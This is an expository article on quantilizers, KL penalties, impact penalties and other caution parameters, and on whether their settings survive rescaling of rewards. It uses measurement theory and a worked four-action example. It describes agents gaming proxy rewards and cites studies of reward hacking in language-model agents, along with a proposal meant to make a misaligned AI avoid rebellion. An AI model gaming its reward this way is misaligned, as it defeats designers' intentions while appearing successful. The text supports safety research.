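# Units and invariances of the parameters that set how cautious an agent is

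## Caution parameters, reward scales and meaningful comparisons

In reinforcement learning, designers train an agent, a program that chooses actions, to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a function computes from what the agent does. Designers write this function by hand or fit it to people's judgements, and it tends to capture only part of what they want, so researchers call it a proxy reward. An agent that pursues a proxy reward very hard can get a high score while producing a result nobody wanted. Several methods restrain the agent, and each has a caution parameter, a number that sets how strongly. One method has the agent pick at random from the best tenth of ordinary actions instead of taking the single best. Another subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of disturbance the agent causes. The caution parameters here are the fraction of actions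 and the size of the penalty.

Rewards have no natural unit. Doubling every reward does not change the task, and the agent that simply maximises reward will behave as before, as will the agent that samples from the best tenth. For the agent that incurs a penalty, however, the penalty is now half as large relative to the reward, so its behaviour may change even though its caution parameter has not. This makes it awkward to copy a setting from one task to another, or to call one agent more cautious than another because its parameter is larger. Psychologists and philosophers faced the same difficulty with temperatures and test scores, and the measurement theory they developed is the natural tool for working out when such copying and comparing makes sense.

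### Why designers hold an agent back

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several of the standard examples of specification gaming, which come from games and simulations. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by driving in a small circle over a single boost instead of completing the race. Agents that were evolved to move fast on legs grew large legs and then fell over. In Carey's own pinball experiment, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

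The gap between goal and intention does little harm when it only loses a boat race, but Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue that the same gap becomes dangerous as the agent becomes more powerful. A weak spam filter can only sort messages, while a very powerful one could also meet its goal by shutting down the internet. *New paper*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presenting work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a stock-trading agent that makes money with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Designers could try to list everything the agent must not do, but the list has to grow with the agent's abilities. The main appeal of limiting how far the agent goes in pursuit of its reward is that it requires no such list.

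*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026) reports that frontier models, without any training on the task, reach high observed reward while doing worse on safety objectives hidden from them. It attributes this more to capable models optimising proxies than to particular training choices. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links the problem mathematically to a caution parameter, the strength of the penalty on a language model for departing from its original behaviour. The gap between the best model under the proxy reward and the best model under the true reward depends on the proxy's mean squared error and the inverse of the penalty strength, so a weak penalty allows a large gap. The proof assumes that proxy rewards are right on average, so it does not cover a proxy that errs consistently in one direction, as the one in the boat race seems to.

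A limit protects the designer if the proxy overstates how well the agent is doing and the ordinary behaviour the agent starts from is decent. If the proxy understates how well the agent is doing, Carey shows that either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a limited agent, which is a compromise between the two. Designers therefore have to tune the limit, because a strict setting is not automatically safe.

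### Five caution parameters

Here r(a) is the reward of an action a, and π(a) is the probability that the agent takes it. The first three parameters below also need a base policy p(a), a distribution over actions that serves as the reference for measuring departures. It might describe how a person would act, or how a language model behaved before reward training.

The quantile size, q, is a parameter of the quantilizer, a design that Taylor proposed. A quantilizer ranks actions by reward and selects from the top down until it has a fraction q of the probability under the base policy, p. It then samples from that fraction in proportion to p. An action wholly inside the top fraction gets probability p(a)/q, an action wholly below it gets zero, and an action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 the agent copies the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent's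 choice approaches the most rewarding action that the base policy ever takes. MIRI advertises the guarantee that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

A KL budget, ε, caps the agent's distance from the base policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / p(a) ),

which is the average log-ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base policy's, taken over the agent's own actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An agent that always takes an action to which the base policy gives probability one half has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Under a budget, the agent maximises expected reward among all policies whose divergence is at most ε.

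The KL coefficient, β, uses the same divergence without a cap. The agent maximises expected reward minus β · KL(π‖p), so β is the amount of reward it gives up per nat of divergence. *Explained Simply*, a short introduction to quantilizers, points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way of training chat models on people's judgements, includes a term of this kind.

The impact coefficient, λ, scales a penalty for effects on the world, without reference to the base policy. If s(a) is the measured side effect of an action, the agent maximises the expected value of r(a) − λ · s(a). Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the idea as U = u − μR, where u is the agent's active goal, μ corresponds to λ, and R measures how different the world is from one in which the AI was never turned on. They wanted u to have an upper bound and R to have none, so that no gain on the goal could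 outweigh an enormous impact. Other designs measure R differently. Attainable utility preservation, for example, uses the change in the agent's ability to achieve other goals.

The pessimism coefficient, κ, sets how heavily the agent penalises uncertainty about the reward itself. The agent has an estimate of each action's reward and a measure, u(a), of how uncertain that estimate is, and it maximises the expected value of the estimate minus κ · u(a). The uncertainty measure is often based on the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists several papers that use such ensembles to reduce over-optimisation.

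Raising q, β, λ or κ makes an agent more cautious, while raising ε makes it less cautious. A penalty coefficient is any number that multiplies a penalty before the agent subtracts the result from reward, so β and λ are both penalty coefficients.

### Four actions

A single small example will carry the calculations. An agent chooses once among four actions:

| Action | Base probability | Reward | Side effect |
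| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wait | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| careful | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| fast | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| reckless | 0.1 | 3 | 6 |

The base policy takes higher-reward actions less often, and side effects grow faster than rewards. The table does not specify how much one unit of reward or one unit of side effect is worth.

### Scales, and statements that depend on them

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to settle whether it is possible to measure human sensation. Its members argued for seven years without agreeing. The psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they disagreed about what measurement is. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he proposed classifying scales by which changes to their numbers leave them fit for their purpose.

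On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so any strictly increasing function is allowed. Mineral hardness is the classic example, since a scale running 1, 2, 3 could equally run 1, 10, 500. On an interval scale the gaps are meaningful too, so the only transformations allowed are x′ = ax + b with a > 0. Examples are calendar dates and temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or duration, also has a true zero and allows only multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet. Stevens also had a nominal scale, for numbers that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) adds the absolute scale, which allows no change. Its example is counting, because the number of people in a room doesn't depend on a choice of unit.

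The type of scale determines which summaries of the data are stable. Stevens notes that the item in the middle of a ranked list stays in the middle under every increasing function, whereas an item at the mean is sure to stay there only under transformations of the form ax + b. Both facts matter a good deal for caution parameters.

Saying that one day was twice as hot as another is not meaningful in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero. If yesterday reached 10 °C and today reached 20 °C, today's Celsius reading is twice yesterday's. In Fahrenheit the same two days reached 50 and 68 degrees, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three days at 60, 79 and 99 °F, where the first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the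 ratio is still 0.95, because the constant added in the conversion cancels when one temperature is subtracted from another, and both rises shrink by the same factor.

Suppes and Zinnes conclude from cases like these that a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the scales in it. A false statement is therefore meaningful if it stays false under all of these transformations. Marcus-Roberts and Roberts gave nearly the same definition in 1987, which Open Measure, a reference site on measurement, reproduces. Roberts described assertions that fail this test as "just artifacts of the particular version of the scale" in use, as quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*.

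Naming the scale gives a definite truth value to a statement that would otherwise lack one. "Today's Fahrenheit reading was 1.10 times yesterday's" is true or false, but, as Suppes and Zinnes observe, it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson calls "Ada is three taller than Boris" nonsense because it names no unit, and a person three inches taller than another is not three feet taller. "The impact coefficient is 2" has the same defect until somebody specifies the units of reward and of side effect.

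Some critics think the rule is too weak. Louis Narens, whose *Theories of Meaningfulness* (2002) is the most extensive treatment, holds that surviving every permissible transformation is not enough. Suppes (2006) agrees in *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness*, a review of that book, and explains why. Under some systems of axioms for comparing probabilities, the only permissible transformation is the one that changes nothing, so every statement passes the test, including ones that should fail. Narens therefore also requires that a meaningful concept be definable from the basic concepts of the theory. Statisticians have made the opposite complaint, that scale types get in the way of useful analysis. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply Stevens's scheme ignore decades of progress in data analysis.

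Neither complaint matters much here. Narens's objection concerns statements that pass the test, while the most useful results about caution parameters concern comparisons that fail it. In response to the statisticians, Mayo-Wilson grants that people may calculate whatever they like from a set of numbers. Scale types matter later, when someone goes from a finding about those numbers to a general claim that mentions no scale. A designer does this when they go from "β = 0.1 worked with this reward model" to "0.1 is a cautious value of β".

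### How much of a reward function matters

Applying the rule to rewards requires knowing which changes of reward are permissible. For an agent that maximises expected reward, the classic answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who studied preferences among lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) in the 1940s. Such preferences determine the reward up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every reward by one positive constant and adds a second constant to each.

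If every reward r becomes c·r + d, with c positive, the expected reward of any lottery becomes c times its old value plus d, so the ranking of lotteries by expected reward does not change.

The converse takes a few more lines. Suppose two reward functions u and v rank all lotteries in the same order. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst, with u(b) > u(w). For any outcome x there is a probability t at which getting x for certain ties, under u, with a lottery that gives b with probability t and w otherwise:

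u(x) = t·u(b) + (1 − t)·u(w).

Because v ranks lotteries the same way, the tie holds under v with the same t. Solving both equations for t gives

( u(x) − u(w) ) / ( u(b) − u(w) ) = t = ( v(x) − v(w) ) / ( v(b) − v(w) ),

and rearranging gives v(x) = c·u(x) + d, where c = ( v(b) − v(w) ) / ( u(b) − u(w) ) and d = v(w) − c·u(w). The constant c is positive because v also ranks b above w. No other kind of transformation preserves the whole ranking.

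In the four-action example, the reward for "careful" is a third of the way from "wait" to "reckless", so the agent is indifferent between "careful" and a lottery that gives "reckless" with probability 1/3 and "wait" otherwise. Squaring the rewards changes them from 0, 1, 2, 3 to 0, 1, 4, 9. This keeps the actions in the same order, but the agent is now indifferent when the probability of "reckless" is 1/9. If that probability is 1/4, squaring raises the lottery's expected reward from 0.75 to 2.25, while the reward for "careful" stays at 1, so the agent switches from "careful" to the lottery. Squaring these rewards is a monotone transformation, which means applying a strictly increasing function to them.

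Reward for such an agent is therefore on an interval scale, where Suppes and Zinnes list utility alongside temperature. Rewards learned from people may carry less information than this, or more, depending on how the people supplied it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse what can be learned from different kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Error-free rankings of behaviours give only ordinal information, which is not enough when the environment involves chance. Noisy comparisons can give more. If people choose the worse option more often when the two are close, and do so according to a particular formula, the size of the difference can be inferred from the error rate. In the simplest version of the formula, people choose the better option about 73 per cent of the time when the gap is one unit of reward, so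 the unit is determined as well. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

A pure maximiser hardly uses the reward scale. Offered the four actions with no lotteries, it picks "reckless" whether the rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3 or 0, 1, 4, 9. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal for it. The unit starts to matter when the agent weighs reward against something else. For agents that maximise reward plus a fixed weight times the randomness of their choices, Skalse and colleagues prove exactly which transformations of the reward leave the randomised policy unchanged, and rescaling is not among them.

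When an agent acts over many steps, designers usually assign reward at each step, but the theorem is about adding the same constant to the total reward of an episode. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding a constant at each step is harmless if episodes run forever and later rewards are discounted at a fixed rate, because every course of action then collects the same extra total. The constant is a case of potential shaping, a standard way of changing rewards without changing the best policy. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward, where γ is the discount and Φ is any function of the state. Setting Φ to c/(γ − 1) everywhere adds exactly c per step.

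This argument no longer works when episodes can end. The shaping function has to be zero at the end of the episode, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes for finite horizons, so it cannot be a nonzero constant. For example, if a short route takes two steps and earns 4 in total, while a long route takes ten steps and earns 5, the agent takes the long one. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes the totals to 2 and −5, so the agent takes the short one. Subtracting anything more than an eighth of a point per step is enough to change its choice. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley, the constant is the entire reward, which Carey describes as usually −1 for every time step. Adding 1 per step makes every total zero, so a car that never leaves the valley does as well as one that reaches the finish at once.

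None of this affects the four-action example, where the agent acts once, or any task whose episodes all have the same length. When episode lengths vary, adding a constant is safe only if it is added to the episode total.

### What a change of reward does to a parameter

Stevens tested a scale by finding which transformations of its values still let it serve its purpose. The same test works for caution parameters if we transform the rewards and check whether some setting of the parameter restores the original behaviour.

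A gardener who covers the plants on cold nights replaces a Celsius thermometer with a Fahrenheit one. The rule "cover them on the coldest tenth of nights" can stay the same, but "cover them below 2 °C" has to be converted to "cover them below 35.6 °F".

Now suppose the gardener covers the plants when the average of a night's lowest and highest readings is below 4.5. One night runs from 0 to 8 degrees, averaging 4, so the gardener covers the plants. Another night stays at 5 throughout, so the gardener leaves them uncovered. Then somebody relabels the thermometer to show the square of each reading. The temperatures keep their order, but the first night now averages 32 and the second 25. No cut-off can reproduce the old decisions, because with any cut-off high enough for the gardener to cover the plants on the first night, the gardener would also cover them on the second.

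Caution parameters can be classified in the same way. B(r, θ) denotes the behaviour (all the probabilities π(a)) that a method produces from rewards r when its parameter is θ, and T denotes a transformation of the rewards.

A parameter θ needs no change under a transformation T if B(T(r), θ) = B(r, θ) for every r. The method is then invariant under T. When T is a rescaling, θ is a reward-free parameter, so a designer can report its value without giving the units of reward.

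A parameter converts under T if some rule, using only θ and T, gives a new value θ′ such that B(T(r), θ′) = B(r, θ). The rule may use the fact that the rewards were doubled, but not the rewards in the particular task, since that would amount to solving the new task and working backwards. Suppes and Zinnes impose the same condition on constants in scientific laws. Their example is y = αx. If x and y are on ratio scales, and a change of units multiplies x by k and y by m, the law still holds with α multiplied by m/k. This is how a density in grams per cubic centimetre is converted to kilograms per cubic metre. A parameter that converts can be used on a new scale as long as its units are reported with it. Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, Dimensional Analysis*, argues more generally that any unambiguous statement that fails the test of meaningfulness will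 pass once its author writes out the constants that vary with the scale.

A parameter has no conversion under T if, for some rewards, no value of θ′ restores the behaviour. Suppes and Zinnes reach this case by putting x and y, related by y = αx, on interval scales. If x is 1 and 2 for two objects and y is 2 and 4, then α = 2 fits both. An interval scale allows adding 1 to every number, but the first object then requires α = 3/2 and the second α = 5/3, so no single constant fits both. If a caution parameter has no conversion, a designer who has only the old setting and the transformation cannot in general restore the old behaviour, because the transformation has changed something that the parameter does not control.

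The same parameter can be convertible under one transformation but not another. The gardener's rule about averages can't be converted when the readings are squared, but it can when they change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the cut-off of 4.5°C becoming 40.1°F.

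## Quantile size depends only on the ranking of actions

Of the five caution parameters, the quantile size q remains valid under the widest range of changes to the reward. A quantilizer with the same q behaves as before if a designer doubles the actions' rewards or applies any other strictly increasing function to them, as long as the function acts on one final number per action. If an action's outcome depends on chance, or its reward is spread over several steps, applying such a function to each outcome or step can reorder the actions, and there may then be no value of q that restores the old behaviour.

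### The definition, with ties

Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, which here means the expected reward v(a) of each action. Let H(a) be the total base probability of all actions with a higher value than a, and T(a) the total base probability of all actions with the same value as a, including a itself. Then

- π(a) = p(a)/q if H(a) + T(a) ≤ q
- π(a) = ( p(a)/T(a) ) · ( q − H(a) )/q if H(a) < q < H(a) + T(a)
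- π(a) = 0 if H(a) ≥ q.

The middle line covers actions at the boundary. Better actions take up H(a) of the top fraction, and the tied actions share the rest in proportion to their base probabilities. This rule comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). According to Carey, Taylor's paper instead allows tied actions to be ranked in any order, so that one fills the remaining space before the next gets any. The two versions agree when there are no ties.

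Let f be any strictly increasing function, and replace every value v(a) with f(v(a)). This preserves the ranking of the actions, including ties, so H(a) and T(a) stay the same for every action. The formula's only other inputs are p and q, which f does not affect, so every π(a) stays the same too.

In the four-action example, suppose q = 0.3. "Reckless" ranks highest and takes up 0.1 of the top 0.3, and "fast" fills the remaining 0.2 exactly. The agent therefore picks "reckless" with probability 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 and "fast" with probability 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. Squaring the rewards turns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 0, 1, 4, 9, which doesn't change their order, so the probabilities stay the same. The agent's expected reward rises from 2.33 to 5.67, while the base policy's rises from 1 to 2. The same behavior therefore gives the agent 2.33 times the base policy's expected reward on the original scale and 2.83 times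 on the squared scale.

The function applied to the scores has to be strictly increasing, because otherwise it can create ties. Designers sometimes clip rewards so that extreme values don't dominate training, and a ceiling of 2 would make "fast" and "reckless" tie. At q = 0.1, the agent always picks "reckless" before clipping. After clipping, it picks "fast" two times out of three if tied actions share the top 10%, or always picks whichever comes first if ties are ordered arbitrarily. Rounding the scores can have the same effect.

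MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, or choosing an action that is good enough. The simplest satisficer has a threshold in units of reward. The designer has to convert that threshold, like the gardener's 2 °C cut-off, whenever the scale changes, but q needs no conversion.

A quantilizer ignores the spacing between rewards, which is a drawback. If "reckless" earned 2.01 instead of 3, the agent would still choose it a third of the time at q = 0.3, even though it earned only 0.01 more than "fast". A designer might prefer an agent that stays close to the base policy when there is little to gain, but no fixed q produces that behavior. On the other hand, if a faulty proxy gave "reckless" a reward of a million, the agent would choose it no more often than before.

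### Outcomes that depend on chance

A gamble with an even chance of a reward of 0 or 10 has an expected reward of 5, so it ranks above a certain reward of 4. If the designer takes the square root of each outcome's reward, the gamble is worth (0 + 3.16)/2 = 1.58 and the certain outcome is worth 2, so the order reverses. If the base policy takes each action half the time, this change makes a quantilizer with q = 0.5 switch from always gambling to always taking the certain reward.

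No other value of q fixes this, because the gamble is now the lower-ranked action. The agent takes it at most half the time, and reaches half only when q = 1. The proof still holds because it covers functions of the expected reward, and taking the square roots of the expected rewards, 5 and 4, preserves their order. Here the designer took the square roots before averaging, which changed the ranking.

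When outcomes depend on chance, positive affine transformations of utility are the only ones guaranteed to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result implies that any other transformation changes the ranking of some pair of lotteries. If those two lotteries are the agent's only actions, with equal base probabilities and q = 0.5, its behaviour changes.

Applying a strictly increasing function to scores can also change the ranking when an agent averages the transformed scores before it ranks. If two reward models give one response scores of 0 and 10 and another response 4 and 4, the first response has the higher average score, but the second has the higher average square root. When each response gets a single score from a single model, any strictly increasing function of that score gives the same ranking.

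Sometimes changing the ranking of actions is the goal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to value additional resources less the more they have, so that they would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but if utility is the square root of dollars, its expected utility is 5, compared with 6.32 for the certain $40. Forethought argues that a misaligned AI with such preferences would take a likely, modest payment over a small chance of successful rebellion. A quantilizer that ranked actions by this utility could behave quite differently from one that ranked them by dollars, even at the same q.

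### Rewards that arrive in steps

Suppose two courses of action each last two steps. One earns 0 and then 9, for a total of 9, and the other earns 4 and then 4, for a total of 8. If the designer takes the square root of the reward at each step, the totals become 0 + 3 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4, so the order reverses again, even though no chance is involved.

Two-step episodes are enough to find the safe functions. Let m be the average of x and y. An episode that earns x and then y has the same total as one that earns m twice, so the two have to tie after the change as well:

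f(x) + f(y) = 2·f(m).

If this holds for all x and y, and f is strictly increasing, then f(x) = cx + d with c positive. If episodes can differ in length, a one-step episode that earns x + y must also tie with a two-step episode that earns x and then y. This requires f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), so d must be zero. That is why adding a constant at every step caused trouble in Mountain Car.

| Where the designer applies the function | Functions that are always safe |
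| --- | --- |
| Final value of each action | Any strictly increasing function |
| Outcome rewards, one certain outcome per action | Any strictly increasing function |
| Outcome rewards, outcomes depend on chance | Positive affine |
| Step rewards, all episodes the same length | Positive affine |
| Step rewards, episodes of different lengths | Multiplication by a positive constant |

An episode's total reward counts as an outcome reward in this table.

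Carey avoided the problem with steps by ranking whole episodes. The base policy consisted of people's recorded attempts at Mountain Car (901 episodes), Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot (3,835), and Video Pinball (380). The quantilizer ranked these by the proxy reward for the whole episode and learned to imitate the top fraction. Applying any strictly increasing function to the episode rewards leaves the selected recordings the same, even if luck affected the results, because the ranking uses the reward each episode actually received rather than an expected reward. The disadvantage is that a lucky attempt ranks as high as a skilful one with the same reward.

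Carey tried quantile sizes from 0.5 down to 0.01 on all three tasks. The sizes needed no conversion between tasks, even though the proxy rewards were distance to the right, forward lean and game points. In Hopper, the agent with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation on the true reward, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse.

### Agents that value a gamble by a quantile

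A quantilizer ranks actions, but it still averages over each action's outcomes. In 1988 the economist Charles Manski studied an alternative that does not average, the quantile maximiser. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) identified the patterns of choice that characterise it. A quantile maximiser has a parameter τ between 0 and 1. To value an action, it adds up the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from worst to best, and stops at the first outcome where the running total reaches τ. The action's value is the reward for that outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. This value is the median reward when τ = 0.5, the reward for the worst possible outcome when τ = 0, and the reward for the best when τ = 1.

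For the gamble between 0 and 10, the running total of probability is 0.5 at the first outcome and 1 at the second. An agent with τ = 0.6 therefore values the gamble at 10 and prefers it to a certain 4. Taking square roots of the outcomes changes these values to 3.16 and 2, and the agent still gambles. An agent with τ = 0.4 values the gamble at 0, so it prefers the certain outcome both before and after the change. Any strictly increasing function f preserves the order of the outcomes and their probabilities, so the agent stops at the same outcome, each action's value changes from v to f(v), and all comparisons between actions stay the same.

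Rostek shows that the choices of such an agent determine its utility only up to a strictly increasing function. Its rewards are therefore on an ordinal scale, while those of an agent that maximises expected reward are on an interval scale. An agent could combine the two ideas by ranking actions by their τ-quantile and then sampling from the top fraction q of the base policy. Applying any strictly increasing function to the outcome rewards would leave its behaviour unchanged. Taking the square root of the reward at each step would still reverse the order of the two-step episodes above, because each episode has only one possible total, which is therefore its τ-quantile.

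The number τ also measures caution. Rostek proves that an agent with a lower τ is at least as averse to downside risk, in a sense that does not depend on the agent's wealth or the size of the gamble. But a low τ does not fully protect against disasters. If the bad outcome of the gamble were minus a million instead of 0, an agent with τ = 0.6 would still value the gamble at 10. Even at τ = 0.05, the agent ignores any disaster with a probability below 5 per cent. Rostek therefore advises against using the rule where the spread of outcomes matters.

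Replacing quantiles with another ordinal rule would not help much. Rostek cites a result by Christopher Chambers (2009) that quantiles are essentially the only rules that use just the order of outcomes and never score an action lower for having better prospects throughout. A designer who wants the agent to distinguish a large disaster from a small one therefore needs more than ordinal information about outcomes.

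### Best-of-n and other methods that use ranks

A designer can often sample from the base policy but can't list its probabilities, as with a language model's responses. The designer can then approximate a quantilizer by drawing n candidates, scoring them, and picking one at random from the top k. The ratio k/n corresponds to q. For a fixed k, a larger n makes the agent less cautious. Setting k = 1 gives best-of-n sampling, a common way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it.

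With n = 3 in the four-action example, the agent avoids "reckless" only if none of the three draws produces it, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so it picks "reckless" 27.1 per cent of the time. The same reasoning gives 38.6 per cent for "fast", 27.9 per cent for "careful" and 6.4 per cent for "wait". Only the order of the rewards affects this calculation. Best-of-3 returns "wait" when all three draws are "wait", whereas a quantilizer with q = 1/3 never waits.

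*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence on ranking to study reward hacking. It assigns each response a quantile u between 0 and 1 by ranking its score against those of other responses to the same prompt. The highest-scoring of n sampled responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 64, it comes from the top 1 per cent of responses about 47 per cent of the time. A flaw in how the reward model scores that top 1 per cent can therefore do a lot of damage while hardly affecting the model's average accuracy.

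Their experiments also show why a setting that needs no units can still be wrong for a new task. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the Tulu reward model scored them. When Tulu was given both question and answer, the share of selected answers that were correct peaked at n = 64. When it was given only the answer, that share peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by about six percentage points by n = 256. The base policy and the candidates were the same in both cases, but changing the reward model's input changed its ranking and therefore the point at which a larger n became harmful.

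If an agent uses only ranks, it makes sense to measure its reward model's error by ranks too. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying the proxy reward by a positive constant changes its mean squared error but not which response best-of-n chooses. They propose counting how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two typical responses is better. They prove that when this error is small and n is well tuned, best-of-n is optimal at producing responses that beat those of the base policy. But because ranks omit magnitudes, a small error on this measure does not guarantee a small loss of expected true reward.

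Sriraman and Block also write that rescaling rewards makes no difference to any algorithm that selects outputs by reward. This claim is too broad. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a method that draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/t), where r is the candidate's reward and t is a temperature. If the candidates are one "fast" and one "reckless" and t = 1, the agent picks "reckless" 73 per cent of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88 per cent.

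Rank rules are also common in general-purpose optimisation. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution, keeps the fraction with the best scores, refits the distribution to them, and repeats. Users typically keep between 1 and 10 per cent, whatever the units of the problem. CMA-ES, a popular method for problems with continuous variables, by default draws 4 + 3·ln d candidates (rounded down) for a problem with d variables. It then moves towards a weighted average of the best half, with weights that depend only on rank. With ten variables, it draws ten candidates and keeps five, and the best one gets 46 per cent of the weight. Information-geometric optimisation, a framework that covers many such methods, replaces each score with a weight based on its quantile, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the search unchanged.

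These default fractions carry over from problem to problem for the same reason q does, but they don't limit how far the search goes. Each round selects from a distribution refitted to what the previous round kept. If the fit were exact, keeping the best tenth three times would reach the top thousandth of the original distribution. The fraction mainly controls the speed of the search, so the designer has to limit the number of rounds to keep the result near the starting point.

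### The cost bound and its zero

The guarantee that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's follows from a limit on each probability. By the definition, π(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is a cost that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base policy's expected cost. The result holds for any non-negative cost function, even an unknown one.

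If the side effect in the example is the cost, the base policy's expected cost is 1.5. At q = 0.3, the quantilizer's expected cost is 3·(2/3) + 6·(1/3) = 4, below the limit of 1.5/0.3 = 5. If "reckless" were the only action with a cost, the quantilizer would reach the limit exactly, because it picks "reckless" 1/0.3 times as often as the base policy. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because an action's chance of being chosen is at most its chance of appearing among the candidates, which is at most n·p(a).

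The limit on probabilities also explains why the spacing between action values doesn't affect a quantilizer. If a policy meets the cost bound for every non-negative cost, then π(a) ≤ p(a)/q for each action, because all the cost could fall on that action. Within those limits, a policy maximizes expected reward by giving the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on. This policy is the quantilizer, and it is the same for every strictly increasing function of the action values.

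The bound requires no reward scale, but it does require a cost scale with a true zero, because "ten times the cost" is a ratio. Subtracting 1 from every side effect in the example changes the costs to −1, 0, 2 and 5, which lowers the base policy's expected cost to 0.5 and the quantilizer's to 3. The quantilizer's expected cost is now six times the base policy's, well over the limit of 3.33. The agent has not changed, but the proof no longer applies because one cost is negative. Multiplying every cost by a positive constant does not affect the bound, because the constant cancels in the ratio.

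Carey works out what happens when the zero is in the wrong place. Suppose the part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out is at most b, and that under the base policy it averages at least −k. Carey's theorem guarantees that under the quantilizer it averages at least

−k/q − b·(1 − q)/q.

When b is zero, this is the ordinary bound. At q = 0.1, the guarantee falls by nine units for each unit the omitted part can rise above zero. If the omitted part has no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

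One way to get a true zero is to define an action's cost as how much worse it leaves things than doing nothing would, counting improvements as zero. The bound is then valid, but it ignores benefits. If ordinary behaviour does harm worth 100 and good worth 101, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do harm worth 1,000 with no guarantee of any of the good. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The bound is easiest to interpret when the cost is 1 if a particular disaster happens and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost is then the probability of that disaster. If the base policy causes the disaster with probability 1 in 1,000, an agent that makes a single choice with q = 0.1 causes it with probability at most 1 in 100. An agent that quantilizes each of many choices separately can raise the overall probability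 more than tenfold.

Although q has no units, the best value for it depends on how large the proxy reward is relative to the part of the reward it omits. Suppose the omitted part is never positive and averages −0.2 under the base policy, so that a quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its expected proxy reward minus 0.2/q. In the four-action example, this is 0.8 at q = 1, 1.67 at q = 0.3 and 1 at q = 0.1, so 0.3 is the best of the three. If the proxy rewards triple while the omitted part stays the same, as if the task had become more valuable but no more dangerous, the guarantees become 2.8, 6.33 and 7, and 0.1 is the best. If the omitted part triples too, only the units have changed, and 0.3 remains the best.

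## KL budgets ignore the size of rewards but not their spacing

Doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them does not change how an agent with a KL budget behaves. The budget ε is therefore a reward-free parameter, like the quantile size q. But other increasing transformations of the rewards can change this agent's behavior, while they never change a quantilizer's. In the four-action example, squaring the rewards changes what the agent with a budget does, and no other value of ε restores the original behavior.

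### The best policy within a budget

In symbols, the agent maximises

Σ π(a)·r(a), subject to KL(π‖p) ≤ ε.

Suppose a designer replaces every r(a) with c·r(a) + d, where c is positive. The ranking of policies by expected reward stays the same. The KL limit depends only on π, p and ε, so it allows the same policies as before, and the best policy within it doesn't change.

This proof works for any limit that leaves out the reward, including the quantilizer's cap of p(a)/q on each probability. The choice of KL divergence matters for the form of the solution, which multiplies each base probability by an exponential function of the reward:

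π\*(a) = p(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z.

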